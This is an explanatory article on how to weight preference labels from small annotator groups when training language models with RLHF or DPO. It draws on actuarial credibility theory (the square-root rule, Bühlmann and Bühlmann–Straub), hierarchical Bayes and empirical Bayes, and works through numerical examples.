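# Weighting small annotator groups in preference data: credibility theory, hierarchical Bayes and pluralistic alignment

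## Preference labels and the problem of small groups

A preference label is one person's judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another. Companies that build language models collect these labels in bulk, mostly from paid annotators (or raters), and train their models toward the responses that people prefer. But annotators disagree, and some of the disagreement is between social groups, such as those defined by age, gender, race or politics. When a group has supplied only a handful of labels, the developer can rely on those, which are a poor guide to what the group thinks, or on the many labels from other people, whose preferences may differ from the group's.

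Statisticians and actuaries have worked on the general form of this problem for decades. Their usual answer is a weighted average of the group's own figure and the wider population's, with weights that reflect how far each can be trusted. Applying this to language models raises the question of how precisely the labels measure the group's view, and the separate question of how much that view should count in a system that everyone uses. The two are easy to confuse, but more data helps answer only the first.

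### From labels to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three phases. First, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on good example answers. Next, the developer samples pairs of responses from that model, asks people which response in each pair is better, and uses their choices to fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

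*Preference Data*, a chapter by Lambert in an online textbook on RLHF, explains that annotators commonly mark a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers then reduce the answer to A or B, which discards the strength of the preference. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract for such data at about $500,000. Many teams new to RLHF use labels from another AI model instead.

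A rule from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects labels to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

which is the logistic function of the difference. Only the difference matters, as Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, points out: adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The rule gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Each label then adds a loss to the training total, namely minus the logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to the annotator's actual choice. That comes to 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the network to make the total small, and if 73 people in 100 choose A, the total is smallest at a gap of about 1.

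Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. For any set of scores, the best language model under the drift penalty has a known mathematical form. Rearranging that formula gives a response's score as the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to the logarithm of the response's probability under the language model divided by its probability under the starting model, and the second depends only on the prompt. The second term cancels in the difference r(A) − r(B), so the developer can put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss and train on the labels directly. Because DPO uses the same labels as the method with a reward model, the same information is missing.

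### What a single score represents

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) represents each training example as a triple of prompt, preferred response and other response, which doesn't record who the annotator was. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses the same format and adds that the labels often come from language models acting as judges, in which case there is no human annotator to record. A model fitted to triples alone treats 10,000 labels from 1,000 people the same as 10,000 labels from one very inconsistent person.

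Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the label but is not an input to the reward model. In their example, the maker of a chatbot for college applicants asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

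In a hypothetical dataset, 80% of the labels come from high-income users, who choose the answer without grant information 90% of the time, and 20% come from low-income users, who choose it 20% of the time. Across all labels, that answer is chosen in 76% of comparisons, which gives a fitted score gap of 1.15 in its favor. Fitted separately, the high-income group has a gap of 2.20 and the low-income group has a gap of −1.39, which favors the other answer. The pooled gap matches neither group's gap, nor the weighted average of the two, which is 1.48. Raj (2026) makes the same criticism about rating scales in *PEBS*, arguing that a pooled fit matches an average rater who need not correspond to any actual person.

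The last phase of training can then amplify the difference. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(k × gap), where the gap is the difference in their scores and k sets how hard the developer pushes toward high scores. If the two answers start at even odds, then with k = 1 the chatbot favours the answer without grant information by about 3 to 1, roughly the split in the labels. With k = 5 it does so by about 318 to 1, so the answer preferred in 24% of the labels is given only about 0.3% of the time.

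Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when there are more than two responses, Bradley–Terry training ranks them by Borda count, given unlimited data and freedom to score each response separately. This voting rule scores a response by the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Real reward models have limited data and use one network for all prompts, so they only approximate this ranking. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule favours broadly acceptable responses and ranks polarising ones lower. It also counts how many people prefer a response but ignores how much they care. If grant information reduces each high-income student's convenience by one unit and gives each low-income student ten units of benefit, including it raises average welfare (0.2 × 10 is more than 0.8 × 1), but the Borda count still favours leaving it out.

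Recording who gave each label doesn't fix this by itself. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) notes that the plain fit assumes identical annotators, and compares it with variants such as CrowdBT, which weight annotators by reliability so that inconsistent ones count less. These variants still assume one true set of scores. On the college-aid question, such a model would treat a low-income student who reliably wants the grant information much like a careless annotator.

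### Kinds of subgroup, and how their labels run short

A subgroup is a set of annotators or users who share a characteristic, and developers have three main ways to define one. They can use a recorded trait such as age or political affiliation, if someone asked for it and the dataset kept the answer. HelpSteer2, a widely used public dataset, has no annotator identities, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). Developers can also use location or language, which is often easier to obtain but usually coarser. Or they can use an algorithm to find clusters of people who label similarly, without demographic information.

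The form of the labels can limit clustering. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise labels alone can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that identification requires rankings of three or more responses. For example, suppose each person gives a single label. If 60% of people prefer A to B, and 60% prefer B to C, the two majorities may be the same people or largely different ones, and collecting more single labels won't show which.

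Grouping annotators by recorded traits can also hide differences within each group. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, warn against assuming that members of a group think alike. Even a well-estimated group average can differ from the preferences of most members.

Labels can be scarce in three ways, and a total count of labels hides the differences between them.

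- **Few people.** OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, relied on about 40 contractors, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report. A group that makes up 5% of users would get two places in a perfectly proportional team. With 33,000 training prompts for the reward model shared evenly, those two people would judge about 1,650 of them. That is a lot of labels, but they describe two people.
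- **Few labels per person.** PRISM, a public dataset with about 1,500 participants, is the opposite case. Raj's training set from it has 26,876 preference pairs from 1,391 people, or about 19 each. Each conversation also belongs to one participant, as *Whose Gold?* notes, so no two people ever judge the same item.
- **Few labels where the group differs.** Low-income students may want the same things as everyone else from a chatbot that explains photosynthesis. If one prompt in a hundred touches on paying for college, 1,000 labels from them include about ten that bear on the disagreement.

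Individual labels are noisy too. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Often there is no second label to check the first against. Most InstructGPT comparisons were labelled only once because of cost. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that aligning to the average labeller may be undesirable where people disagree, and that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers might want to give that group's labels more weight. That proposal concerns how much the group's view should count, so it would apply even if that view were known perfectly.

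### Complete, no and partial pooling

Statisticians have a standard set of options for estimating a group's view from limited data. *Multilevel linear models*, a chapter in a textbook by Gelman and Hill, illustrates them with measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses across 85 Minnesota counties. Complete pooling gives every county the same average. No pooling estimates each county from its own houses alone. With no pooling, Lac Qui Parle has the highest estimated radon level in the state, based on only two measurements. It may well be a high-radon county, but counties with little data tend to land at the extremes by chance, so no pooling exaggerates how much counties differ.

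Partial pooling blends the two estimates and gives the county's own data more weight as measurements accumulate. Given the spread between counties in the radon data, the statewide pattern is about as informative as five measurements from the county itself. A county's estimate is therefore closer to the state average until it has about five measurements, and closer to the county's own average after that.

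Yes-or-no data, which is closer to preference labels, behaves similarly. A case study for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, uses 18 baseball players from the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente got a hit in 18 of his first 45 attempts, or 40%, while the 18 players together managed 27%. Over the rest of the season, Clemente's rate fell toward the group average, to 35%. Max Alvis also moved toward the average, from 16% to 20%, while Billy Williams rose past it, from 22% to 33%. Blending each player's early rate with the group average improves the typical estimate, but not every estimate.

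The underlying tradeoff is between bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and an estimate's average over many repeated samples. Variance measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to the next. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. In the example of the low-income students, suppose each of two prompts has five labels, each from a different student. On the college-aid prompt, 20% of low-income students truly prefer response A, the one without grant information. On an everyday prompt, 70% truly prefer response A. Among all users, 76% prefer response A on each prompt, and for simplicity we treat this figure as exact.

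| Estimate of the group's preference for A | Squared error, college-aid prompt | Squared error, everyday prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete pooling (76% for everyone) | 0.314 | 0.004 |
| No pooling (the group's five labels) | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| Partial pooling with the best possible weight | 0.029 | 0.003 |

Complete pooling has no variance here and is nearly all right on the everyday prompt, but on the college-aid prompt its bias is enormous. No pooling has no bias, and on the everyday prompt its error is about 12 times as large. The group would need 59 labels on that prompt before its own average beat the pooled figure. (No pooling has a further problem with so few labels. About one time in three, all five students would reject A on the college-aid prompt, and a Bradley–Terry fit to the group alone would then push the gap in scores toward infinity.)

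The best weight on the group's own labels is 0.91 for the college-aid prompt and 0.08 for the everyday one. The developer can't calculate these weights from the five labels alone, because they depend on how much the group really differs, which is what the developer wants to find out. But the developer can use data from many groups or many prompts to estimate how much groups typically differ, which statisticians call the between-group variance. Complete pooling is equivalent to setting this variance to zero, and no pooling to setting it to infinity. A typical value can still produce a bad weight for an untypical prompt. If the weight were tuned to everyday prompts, these students' labels would have too little influence on how the model answers their questions about the Pell Grant.

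Three families of methods set the balance differently. The credibility formula, which comes from insurance, computes a weight from the between-group variance and the noise in the group's own average. Hierarchical Bayesian models treat each group's view as a draw from a shared distribution and estimate that distribution along with the groups' views. Pluralistic alignment methods, which train or steer AI systems to serve people whose values differ, mostly adjust the training itself. *PAFO* (2026), for instance, first trains a reward model on everyone's labels, and this model tends to reproduce the majority's preferences. It then continues training on the minority's labels to get a second model. The second model also blends the two groups' preferences, because it starts from the majority's scores and moves toward the minority's, but how far it moves depends on how long and how hard the developer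 trains it.

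## The credibility formula and how actuaries derived it

Insurers face the problem of small groups whenever they set prices. They sort policyholders into classes, such as trades or districts, and charge each class a rate that should cover its expected losses. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, a study text for actuaries, describe carpenters who pay $10 for workers' compensation insurance per $100 of payroll, while their recent losses point to a rate of $5. If the insurer covers only a few carpenters, chance could explain the low losses, and a $5 rate would soon lose money. But if carpenters are safer than the insurer thought, a $10 rate overcharges them.

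Actuaries settle on a rate in between:

new rate = Z × (rate from the group's own data) + (1 − Z) × (rate from other information).

The weight Z, which runs from 0 to 1, is called the credibility factor. The other information, here the old $10 rate, is called the complement of credibility. With Z = 0.4, the carpenters would pay $8.

In the 1962 primer *An Introduction to Credibility Theory*, Longley-Cook says the word "credibility" comes from the credence that an actuary thinks a body of data deserves. Longley-Cook insists that credibility depends on the purpose and on what the actuary already knows, as well as on the data. Fire marshals' reports from Oregon may deserve a high weight in setting some of Oregon's fire rates and a lower one in Pennsylvania. The low-income students' labels likewise deserved far more weight on the college-aid prompt than on the everyday one.

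### Full credibility and the square-root rule

The oldest method, limited-fluctuation credibility, begins by asking how much data would deserve a weight of 1. Albert Mowbray raised the question in the actuaries' proceedings in 1914. A common standard is that the observed number of claims should fall within 5% of the expected number 90% of the time. If claims arrive independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. So if the insurer expects n₀ claims, the standard deviation is √n₀. A normal variable stays within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time, which gives

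1.645 × √n₀ = 0.05 × n₀, so n₀ = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims.

A class with at least 1,082 claims gets full credibility, and its rate comes from its own data alone. A class with fewer claims, n, gets

Z = √(n / n₀).

*Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, an open textbook chapter whose first version Dean also wrote, explains the square root. The class's own data enter the estimate as Z times their average. If one observation has variance σ², that term has variance Z²σ²/n. Setting Z² = n/n₀ makes this σ²/n₀, the variance the actuary already accepts for a class that just reaches full credibility. A small class's data therefore can't make its rates fluctuate more than that. With 271 claims, a quarter of the standard, Z is 0.5.

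Suppose that people across the population prefer the more cautious of two responses 60% of the time. One group has given 12 labels, of which 9, or 75%, favour the cautious response. Each label adds either one cautious choice or none, so the number of cautious choices is not Poisson. For such counts, Mahler and Dean multiply the full-credibility standard by the ratio of variance to mean, which here is (0.6 × 0.4)/0.6 = 0.4. Full credibility then takes about 433 cautious choices, or 722 labels. With 12 labels, the group has a credibility of Z = √(12/722), about 0.13, and the blended estimate is 62%.

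Longley-Cook concedes that the choice of confidence level and tolerance is arbitrary, and loosening the tolerance from 5% to 10% doubles Z from 0.13 to 0.26. Z also depends on which response the developer counts, because the tolerance is a percentage of that response's share. If the developer counts choices of the bolder response, which people prefer 40% of the time, a 5% tolerance is two percentage points instead of three. Full credibility then takes 1,624 labels and Z drops from 0.13 to 0.09, although the data are identical. Insurers don't have this problem because they count only accidents, not their absence.

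A more serious fault is that the square-root rule has no term for how much groups differ. If every group's true rate lay between 59% and 61%, the 12 labels would add almost nothing to the population figure. If groups ranged from 20% to 90%, the population figure would be a poor guide and the 12 labels would add a lot. The rule gives the labels a weight of 0.13 in both cases. It limits how far chance can move an estimate, which is a different aim from getting the estimate close to the truth.

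### Bühlmann's best linear estimate

By the 1960s American actuaries were using two formulas for Z, a square-root formula and n/(n + k), where k is a constant. In *Experience Rating and Credibility*, a conference report published in 1967, Bühlmann found it remarkable that the credibility method worked so well in practice with so little theory behind it. The report ends with a one-page derivation of n/(n + k) that also determines k.

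Let θ be a group's true rate. True rates vary from group to group around the population mean μ, with between-group variance τ². Single observations vary around their own group's θ, with a variance that averages σ² across groups. The actuary sees x̄, the mean of n observations from one group, and looks for the straight-line estimate a + b·x̄ that comes closest to θ on average. Its error splits into two pieces:

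a + b·x̄ − θ = b(x̄ − θ) + [a − (1 − b)θ].

The piece b(x̄ − θ) is sampling noise. It averages zero whatever θ is, so when the actuary squares the error and averages it, the cross term vanishes. The noise contributes b²V, where V = σ²/n is the sampling variance of x̄. The bracket is smallest, on average, when a = (1 − b)μ, and it then contributes (1 − b)²τ². That leaves one number to choose:

expected squared error = b²V + (1 − b)²τ².

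Raising b lets in more noise, and lowering it ignores more of the real difference between groups. Setting the derivative to zero gives bV = (1 − b)τ², and so

b = τ² / (τ² + V) = n / (n + k), with k = σ² / τ².

The coefficient b is the credibility factor Z, and the constant a is the population mean multiplied by the remaining weight, 1 − Z. The constant k is the number of observations at which a group's own data and the wider estimate get equal weight. In the Minnesota radon data, k was about five.

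Bühlmann's proof assumes no particular distribution for the observations or the true rates, but it considers only estimates that are linear in the observations. In some standard cases, including yes-or-no data with a suitable prior, the best linear estimate is also the full Bayesian estimate.

Bühlmann did not think that a small squared error was reason enough to use such an estimate, and added a condition closer to fairness. Take all the policyholders who have the same claims record. Their premiums, added together, should cover their losses. For preference labels, the matching condition is that if many groups each gave 9 cautious choices out of 12, the estimate should be right for those groups on average. It can still be wrong for any one of them. (Strictly, the full conditional average meets this condition, and the credibility formula is the best straight-line approximation to it.)

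### Twelve labels, worked through

The only new ingredient is τ². Suppose it is 0.01, so that groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around 60%. A single yes-or-no label drawn from the whole population has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Of this, 0.01 comes from differences between groups, which leaves 0.23 within them. Then

k = 0.23 / 0.01 = 23, Z = 12 / (12 + 23) = 0.34, estimate = 0.34 × 75% + 0.66 × 60% ≈ 65%.

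You can get the same answer by adding 23 imaginary labels, split 60:40, to the group's 12 real ones, which makes 22.8 cautious choices out of 35.

| Method | Z | Estimate for the group | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete pooling | 0 | 60% | 0.0100 |
| Square-root rule | 0.13 | 62% | 0.0079 |
| Bühlmann | 0.34 | 65% | 0.0066 |
| No pooling | 1 | 75% | 0.0192 |

The errors are averages over all the groups that might have supplied the labels. Bühlmann's weight has the smallest error by construction, but the square-root rule still has a smaller error than either extreme, which may be part of why it worked so well for insurers.

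The estimate depends mostly on τ². With the same 12 labels, a τ² of 0.001 would give k = 239 and Z = 0.05, while a τ² of 0.04 would give k = 5, Z = 0.71 and an estimate of about 71%.

More labels raise Z quickly at first and then slowly. With τ² = 0.01, Z reaches 0.5 at 23 labels and 0.9 at 207. After that the shortfall from 1 is roughly k/n, as *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) points out, so halving it takes twice as many labels. At 722 labels, where the square-root rule would give the population figure no weight, Bühlmann's Z is 0.97.

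### The same twelve labels from three people

So far each label has come from a different person. Suppose instead that three people gave four labels each. Two of them chose the cautious response every time, and the third chose it once. The total is still 9 out of 12, but it now seems to tell us more about two cautious people than about the group.

Bühlmann noted that the proof survives when observations are not independent, as long as the actuary replaces σ²/n with the correct variance of the average. Say that 0.05 of the 0.23 is variance between people in the same group, and 0.18 is variance between one person's labels. Differences between people average out only over people, and the rest averages out over labels:

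V = 0.05/3 + 0.18/12 = 0.0317, Z = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0317) = 0.24.

The estimate falls from 65% to 64%, and the 12 labels carry as much information as about seven labels from different people. When everyone supplies the same number of labels, a simpler calculation that treats each person's average as one observation gives the same result. Each average has variance 0.05 + 0.18/4 = 0.095 around the group's rate, so k is 9.5 people and Z = 3/(3 + 9.5) = 0.24.

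Asking the same three people for more labels helps very little. Even with unlimited labels, V can't fall below 0.05/3, which caps Z at 0.375. Fourteen people with one label each would give a slightly higher Z.

The gap is much wider at the scale of a real project. The group with two places on InstructGPT's team would have about 1,650 labels between them. Using the variances from this example, a developer who counted labels would set Z at 0.99. One who counted people would set it at 0.28, because labels beyond the first few dozen do little to reduce the uncertainty about how closely those two people resemble the rest of their group.

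To make this correction, the developer must know which labels came from the same person, and some people must have given more than one label. PRISM meets both conditions. HelpSteer2 does not record annotators, so nobody can calculate the right V from it. V also needs a term for variation between prompts if, say, all 12 labels concern the same two prompts, because more labels on those prompts would not reduce that part of the variance.

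### Unequal volumes and groups inside groups

Bühlmann's formula treats every observation as equally informative. Commercial insurance breaks this assumption, because a company may insure 9 vehicles one year and 15 two years later. In 1970 Bühlmann and Erwin Straub extended the model to handle these changing numbers. An average over w vehicles has variance σ²/w, so the actuary weights each year's claim rate by that year's number of vehicles and sets Z = m/(m + k), where m is the total number of vehicle-years.

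*Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* includes an exercise about a fleet with 9, 12 and 15 vehicles in successive years and 13 claims in all. Comparable fleets average 0.5 claims per vehicle per year, and the exercise's assumptions make k equal to 10. The fleet's own rate is 13/36, or 0.36, and Z is 36/(36 + 10), or 0.78. The blended rate is therefore 0.39, which predicts about seven claims from the 18 vehicles insured in the fourth year.

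For preference data, the Bühlmann–Straub model lets groups of very different sizes share one k. A group with 1,200 labels gets Z = 0.98 and the group with 12 gets 0.34, again assuming each label comes from a different person. Insurers want the blended estimates to add up to the total losses, and the same chapter shows that this requires a wider estimate in which each group's average is weighted by its Z. Suppose one group gave 1,200 labels, 60% of them cautious, and three others gave 12 each, 75% of them cautious. The plain average over labels is 60%, almost exactly the large group's figure, so a developer who uses it is in effect pulling the small groups toward the large one. The Z-weighted average is 68%, because the large group counts about three times as much as each small one instead of a hundred times.

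Hierarchical credibility applies the formula at several levels, with people inside groups and groups inside the population. In the running example, the variance among one person's labels is 0.18 and the variance between people is 0.05, so a person with m labels has a credibility of m/(m + 3.6). The group's average weights each person by their credibility, and its sampling variance V is 0.05 divided by the sum of these weights. With four labels from each of three people, the group's credibility Z is 0.24, as before. If one person gave ten of the labels and the other two gave one each, Z would fall to 0.19, a difference that counting people would not show.

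Groups can also belong to larger groups, which then supply the wider estimate. Suppose the 12-label group, again with 12 different people, belongs to a language community whose rate is firmly established at 70%, and that subgroups vary around their community's rate with a variance of only 0.004. The within-group variance becomes 0.206, k rises to 51.5 and Z drops to 0.19. The estimate still rises to 71%, because the group's own rate is now averaged with 70% instead of 60%. With so few labels, choosing a better wider estimate changed the result by more than the difference between the square-root rule and Bühlmann's formula.

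*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses a hierarchy of this kind to price insurance for self-driving cars, and adds a learned measure of how similar their operating conditions are. It tests this approach by leaving out one city at a time and predicting that city's record from the others. The comparable test for preference labels would be to hide one group and predict its choices from those of the remaining groups.

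### Estimating the two variances

Everything above took σ² and τ² as given. Bühlmann wrote in 1967 that estimating them was a problem that "has not yet been attacked". The estimators that textbooks now teach are short. For σ², the actuary calculates the variance of the observations inside each group and averages it over groups. For τ², the actuary calculates the variance of the group averages and subtracts the part that chance would produce:

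estimated τ² = (variance of the group averages) − (estimated σ²)/n.

The subtraction matters because group averages differ even when the groups' true rates are identical. With unequal volumes, where group i has mᵢ observations and average x̄ᵢ, there are r groups, and m and x̄ are the total and the overall average, the formula becomes

estimated τ² = [Σ mᵢ(x̄ᵢ − x̄)² − (r − 1) × estimated σ²] / (m − Σ mᵢ²/m).

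Suppose five groups give 12 labels each, and the numbers of cautious choices are 9, 8, 7, 6 and 6. The group averages run from 50% to 75%, with a variance of 0.012. The estimated σ² is 0.25, so chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.021. Subtracting this from the observed variance gives an estimate of −0.009 for τ², even though the groups appear to disagree.

A variance can't be negative, so when the estimate of the between-group variance is negative, the textbook chapter concludes that the method has failed because noise within the groups has obscured the differences between them. A common convention, which Raj follows in work on raters' scoring habits, is to replace a negative estimate with zero. Every group's Z is then zero, which returns the developer to complete pooling.

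That zero does not show that the groups agree. Suppose the true τ² is 0.01 and each group gives 12 labels, each from a different person. If the group averages are roughly normal, the estimate is negative about 38% of the time with five groups, 14% with twenty and 0.3% with a hundred. With five groups, its standard error is about 0.02, twice the true τ². Collecting more labels from the same five groups helps only up to a point, because five true rates are too few to estimate precisely how much true rates vary. Even if the developer knew all five exactly, the standard error would be about 70% of τ².

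Raj proves a bound on the squared error of the estimated τ² that is inversely proportional to the number of raters. This is reassuring for Raj's data, which has 1,394 raters, but a developer who compares age bands or political parties may have only three to ten groups, and the estimate is then close to a guess. With so few groups, actuaries sometimes set k by judgement. A developer could also borrow τ² from similar questions that more groups have answered, or put a prior distribution on it, as Bayesian models do.

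Moderate errors in τ² have only a small effect on the formula's accuracy. In the 12-label example, using a τ² twice the true size raises the expected squared error by 12%, and using half the true size raises it by 8%. Setting τ² to zero raises it by 52%. So when the estimate of τ² is negative, a small positive guess is usually better than zero, unless there is an independent reason to think the groups agree.

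Repeated labels distort these estimates too. In the earlier example of groups of three people with four labels each, suppose the developer applies the formulas to individual labels as if each came from a different person. The developer then subtracts too little for chance and counts some of the variance between people as variance between groups. On average, the estimated τ² is near 0.024 instead of 0.01, which would put Z at about 0.57 when the right weight is 0.24. Using each person's average as the unit removes this error.

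At the other extreme, people may give only one label each. Actuaries can sometimes estimate τ² from a single count per policyholder by assuming that counts are Poisson, so that any variance beyond the mean comes from differences between policyholders. In one exercise from the textbook chapter, 2,000 policyholders have an average of 0.86 claims over five years with a variance of 1.14, so about 0.28 is variance between policyholders. This doesn't work for yes-or-no labels. If 60% of single labels are cautious, their variance is 0.24 whether everyone chooses caution 60% of the time or 60% of people always choose it and the rest never do.

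### Credibility in insurance and in alignment research

Insurers still use credibility routinely. According to *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, another textbook chapter, US actuaries have a professional standard for it, and some insurance laws require it. Recent uses include groups much like small annotator groups. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (2026) uses a version of Bühlmann–Straub to produce stable risk figures for groups in group life insurance, where a single group may have little data. *Forecasting sub-population mortality using credibility theory* (2025) applies the theory to death rates in parts of a national population.

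Some of this work questions the shape of the n/(n + k) curve. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026) adds a parameter for how steeply Z rises with account size, and finds that in its commercial insurance data Z should rise more gradually than Bühlmann–Straub implies. Labels from a fixed set of annotators would also produce a flatter curve, because each extra label from the same person adds less information than the one before.

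No paper on aligning language models appears to apply Bühlmann's formula by name. Raj's paper comes closest. It applies the same weight, τ²/(τ² + V), to individual raters, but credits it to statisticians outside insurance and does not cite Bühlmann. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, connects disagreement among annotators to hierarchical and random-effects models, the family that includes Bühlmann's model.

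In the actuarial paper *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer*, Padayachy, Richman and colleagues (2025) build a credibility weight into a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Their network blends what it has learned about one policy with what it has learned about all policies, and it can draw on similar policies to price a car model missing from its training data. They test it on French motor insurance claims and note that the links between credibility theory and machine-learning methods for adapting to new tasks have had little attention.

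## Hierarchical Bayesian models of group preference

Bühlmann found the best weight without assuming a particular distribution for the groups' true rates, whereas a Bayesian analysis assumes one. This prior distribution describes what a developer believes about a group's true rate before seeing its labels. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the labels to give a posterior distribution, which describes what to believe afterwards. A hierarchical model also estimates the prior from all the groups' labels. In the simplest case it gives the same estimate as credibility theory, but the extra assumptions also provide a measure of uncertainty and a way to handle raters, prompts and overlapping traits together.

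### The credibility estimate as a posterior mean

The usual prior for a yes-or-no rate θ is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a + b), and it gets narrower as a + b grows. If n people give one label each and x of them choose the cautious response, the probability of that result is proportional to θ^x × (1−θ)^(n−x). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add and the posterior is another Beta distribution, with parameters a + x and b + n − x. Nguyen, Pal and Dang (2026), in *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method*, give its mean as (x + a)/(n + a + b), which can be rearranged as

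posterior mean = Z × (x/n) + (1 − Z) × a/(a + b), with Z = n/(n + a + b).

This is the credibility formula with k = a + b. In the 12-label example, the population rate was 60% and k was 23, so the prior is Beta(13.8, 9.2). Its variance is 0.6 × 0.4/24 = 0.01, the same τ² as before. After nine cautious choices out of 12, the prior updates to Beta(22.8, 12.2), whose mean is 65%.

The posterior also gives a 95% probability that the group's true rate lies between 49% and 80%. The prior range was 40% to 79%, so the 12 labels mostly ruled out low values. The probability that the group prefers the cautious response (a rate above 50%) is about 97%, but the probability that it is more cautious than the population is only about 74%. The second figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know whether this group needs different treatment, and it can't be worked out from the 65% estimate alone.

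### When the match is exact

By the 1950s, actuaries knew that the credibility formula gave the exact Bayesian answer for a few combinations of data and prior, including yes-or-no data with a Beta prior. In 1974, Jewell's *Credible Means Are Exact Bayesian for Exponential Families* extended this result to a large class of distributions, each paired with its "natural conjugate" prior, which keeps its form when updated with data. The class includes normal data with a normal prior and Poisson counts with a gamma prior. A year later, Jewell's *Regularity Conditions for Exact Credibility* corrected the claim by adding conditions on how the prior behaves at the edge of its range, which the Beta case meets.

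Kaas, Dannenburg and Goovaerts, in *Exact Credibility for Weighted Observations*, proved the same for groups with unequal amounts of data. When people are nested inside groups, their proof of exactness assumes that all the distributions are normal, so the credibility estimate is generally an approximation for yes-or-no labels from raters who label more than once.

Outside these cases the formula is still the best straight-line estimate, but it can fit poorly. If half of all groups have a true rate of 50% and the other half 70%, the mean is still 60% and τ² is still 0.01, so the credibility formula doesn't change. For 9 cautious choices out of 12, it gives 65%, close to the exact posterior mean of 66%. For 12 out of 12, it gives 74%, a rate that no group has, while the exact posterior mean is just under 70%.

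A developer can't easily check the prior's shape from small groups. *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families* (Diaconis and Ylvisaker, 1979) shows that for n yes-or-no observations, any prior whose first n + 1 moments (the averages of θ, θ², θ³ and so on) match those of a Beta distribution gives a posterior mean that is linear in the number of yes answers. Twelve labels per group therefore provide no information about the prior beyond its thirteenth moment, and in practice they provide little beyond its mean and variance.

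### Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein estimator

The calculation above took the prior as given. Empirical Bayes methods assume the prior's general form, estimate its parameters from all the groups' data, and then proceed as if the estimates were correct. They assume more than credibility theory, which needs only means and variances, and less than full hierarchical Bayes, which also puts a prior on the prior's parameters.

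Fitting the prior requires data from several groups. Nguyen and colleagues tried to fit a Beta prior to a single group's count by maximum likelihood and proved that no finite solution exists. For a group with 9 cautious choices out of 12, the fit keeps improving as the prior concentrates around 75%, the group's own rate. The resulting estimate is 75%, the same as with no pooling.

The best-known empirical Bayes estimator began as something else. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein showed that, for three or more normal averages with the same known variance, a shrunken estimate has a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true values are. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, rederived it from a normal prior. In the version that shrinks toward the overall average of m groups, the group averages vary around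 that average with variance τ² + V. If S is the sum of their squared deviations, then (m − 3)V/S is an unbiased estimate of V/(τ² + V), which is 1 − Z. So

estimated Z = 1 − (m − 3)V/S.

On the baseball data, Efron and Morris estimated a weight of 0.21 for each player's own record. Total squared error, on a transformed scale, fell from 17.56 to 5.01. The estimates improved for 15 of the 18 players and got worse for three, including Roberto Clemente, the best hitter. This can happen because the guarantee applies only to the total error.

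There is no such guarantee for yes-or-no data. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 1971 proof that no estimator of several binomial rates beats the raw rates for every set of true values. Part of the reason is that if every group were unanimous, the raw rates would have no error, and any shrinkage would add some. Blending preference labels therefore relies on the assumption that groups resemble one another to some degree.

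The estimated Z can be negative, which would push a group's estimate to the wrong side of the average. *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024) describes *positive-part* versions, which set a negative Z to zero, much as actuaries do with a negative estimate of τ². The two rules can give different values of Z. For the previous section's five groups, the actuaries' rule gave zero, while the James–Stein formula gives about 0.11.

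With so few groups, treating either number as the truth makes the results look too certain. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) calls this the predominant practice and notes that analysts often defend it by pointing to sample sizes in the thousands. A developer comparing age bands has too few groups to use that defence. *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation* (Sen, Hirose and Lahiri, 2025) reviews ways to widen the intervals. A method from 1975 has a coverage error that shrinks only in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of groups, so the error can be large when m is small. Newer methods reduce it to the order of 1/m^1.5.

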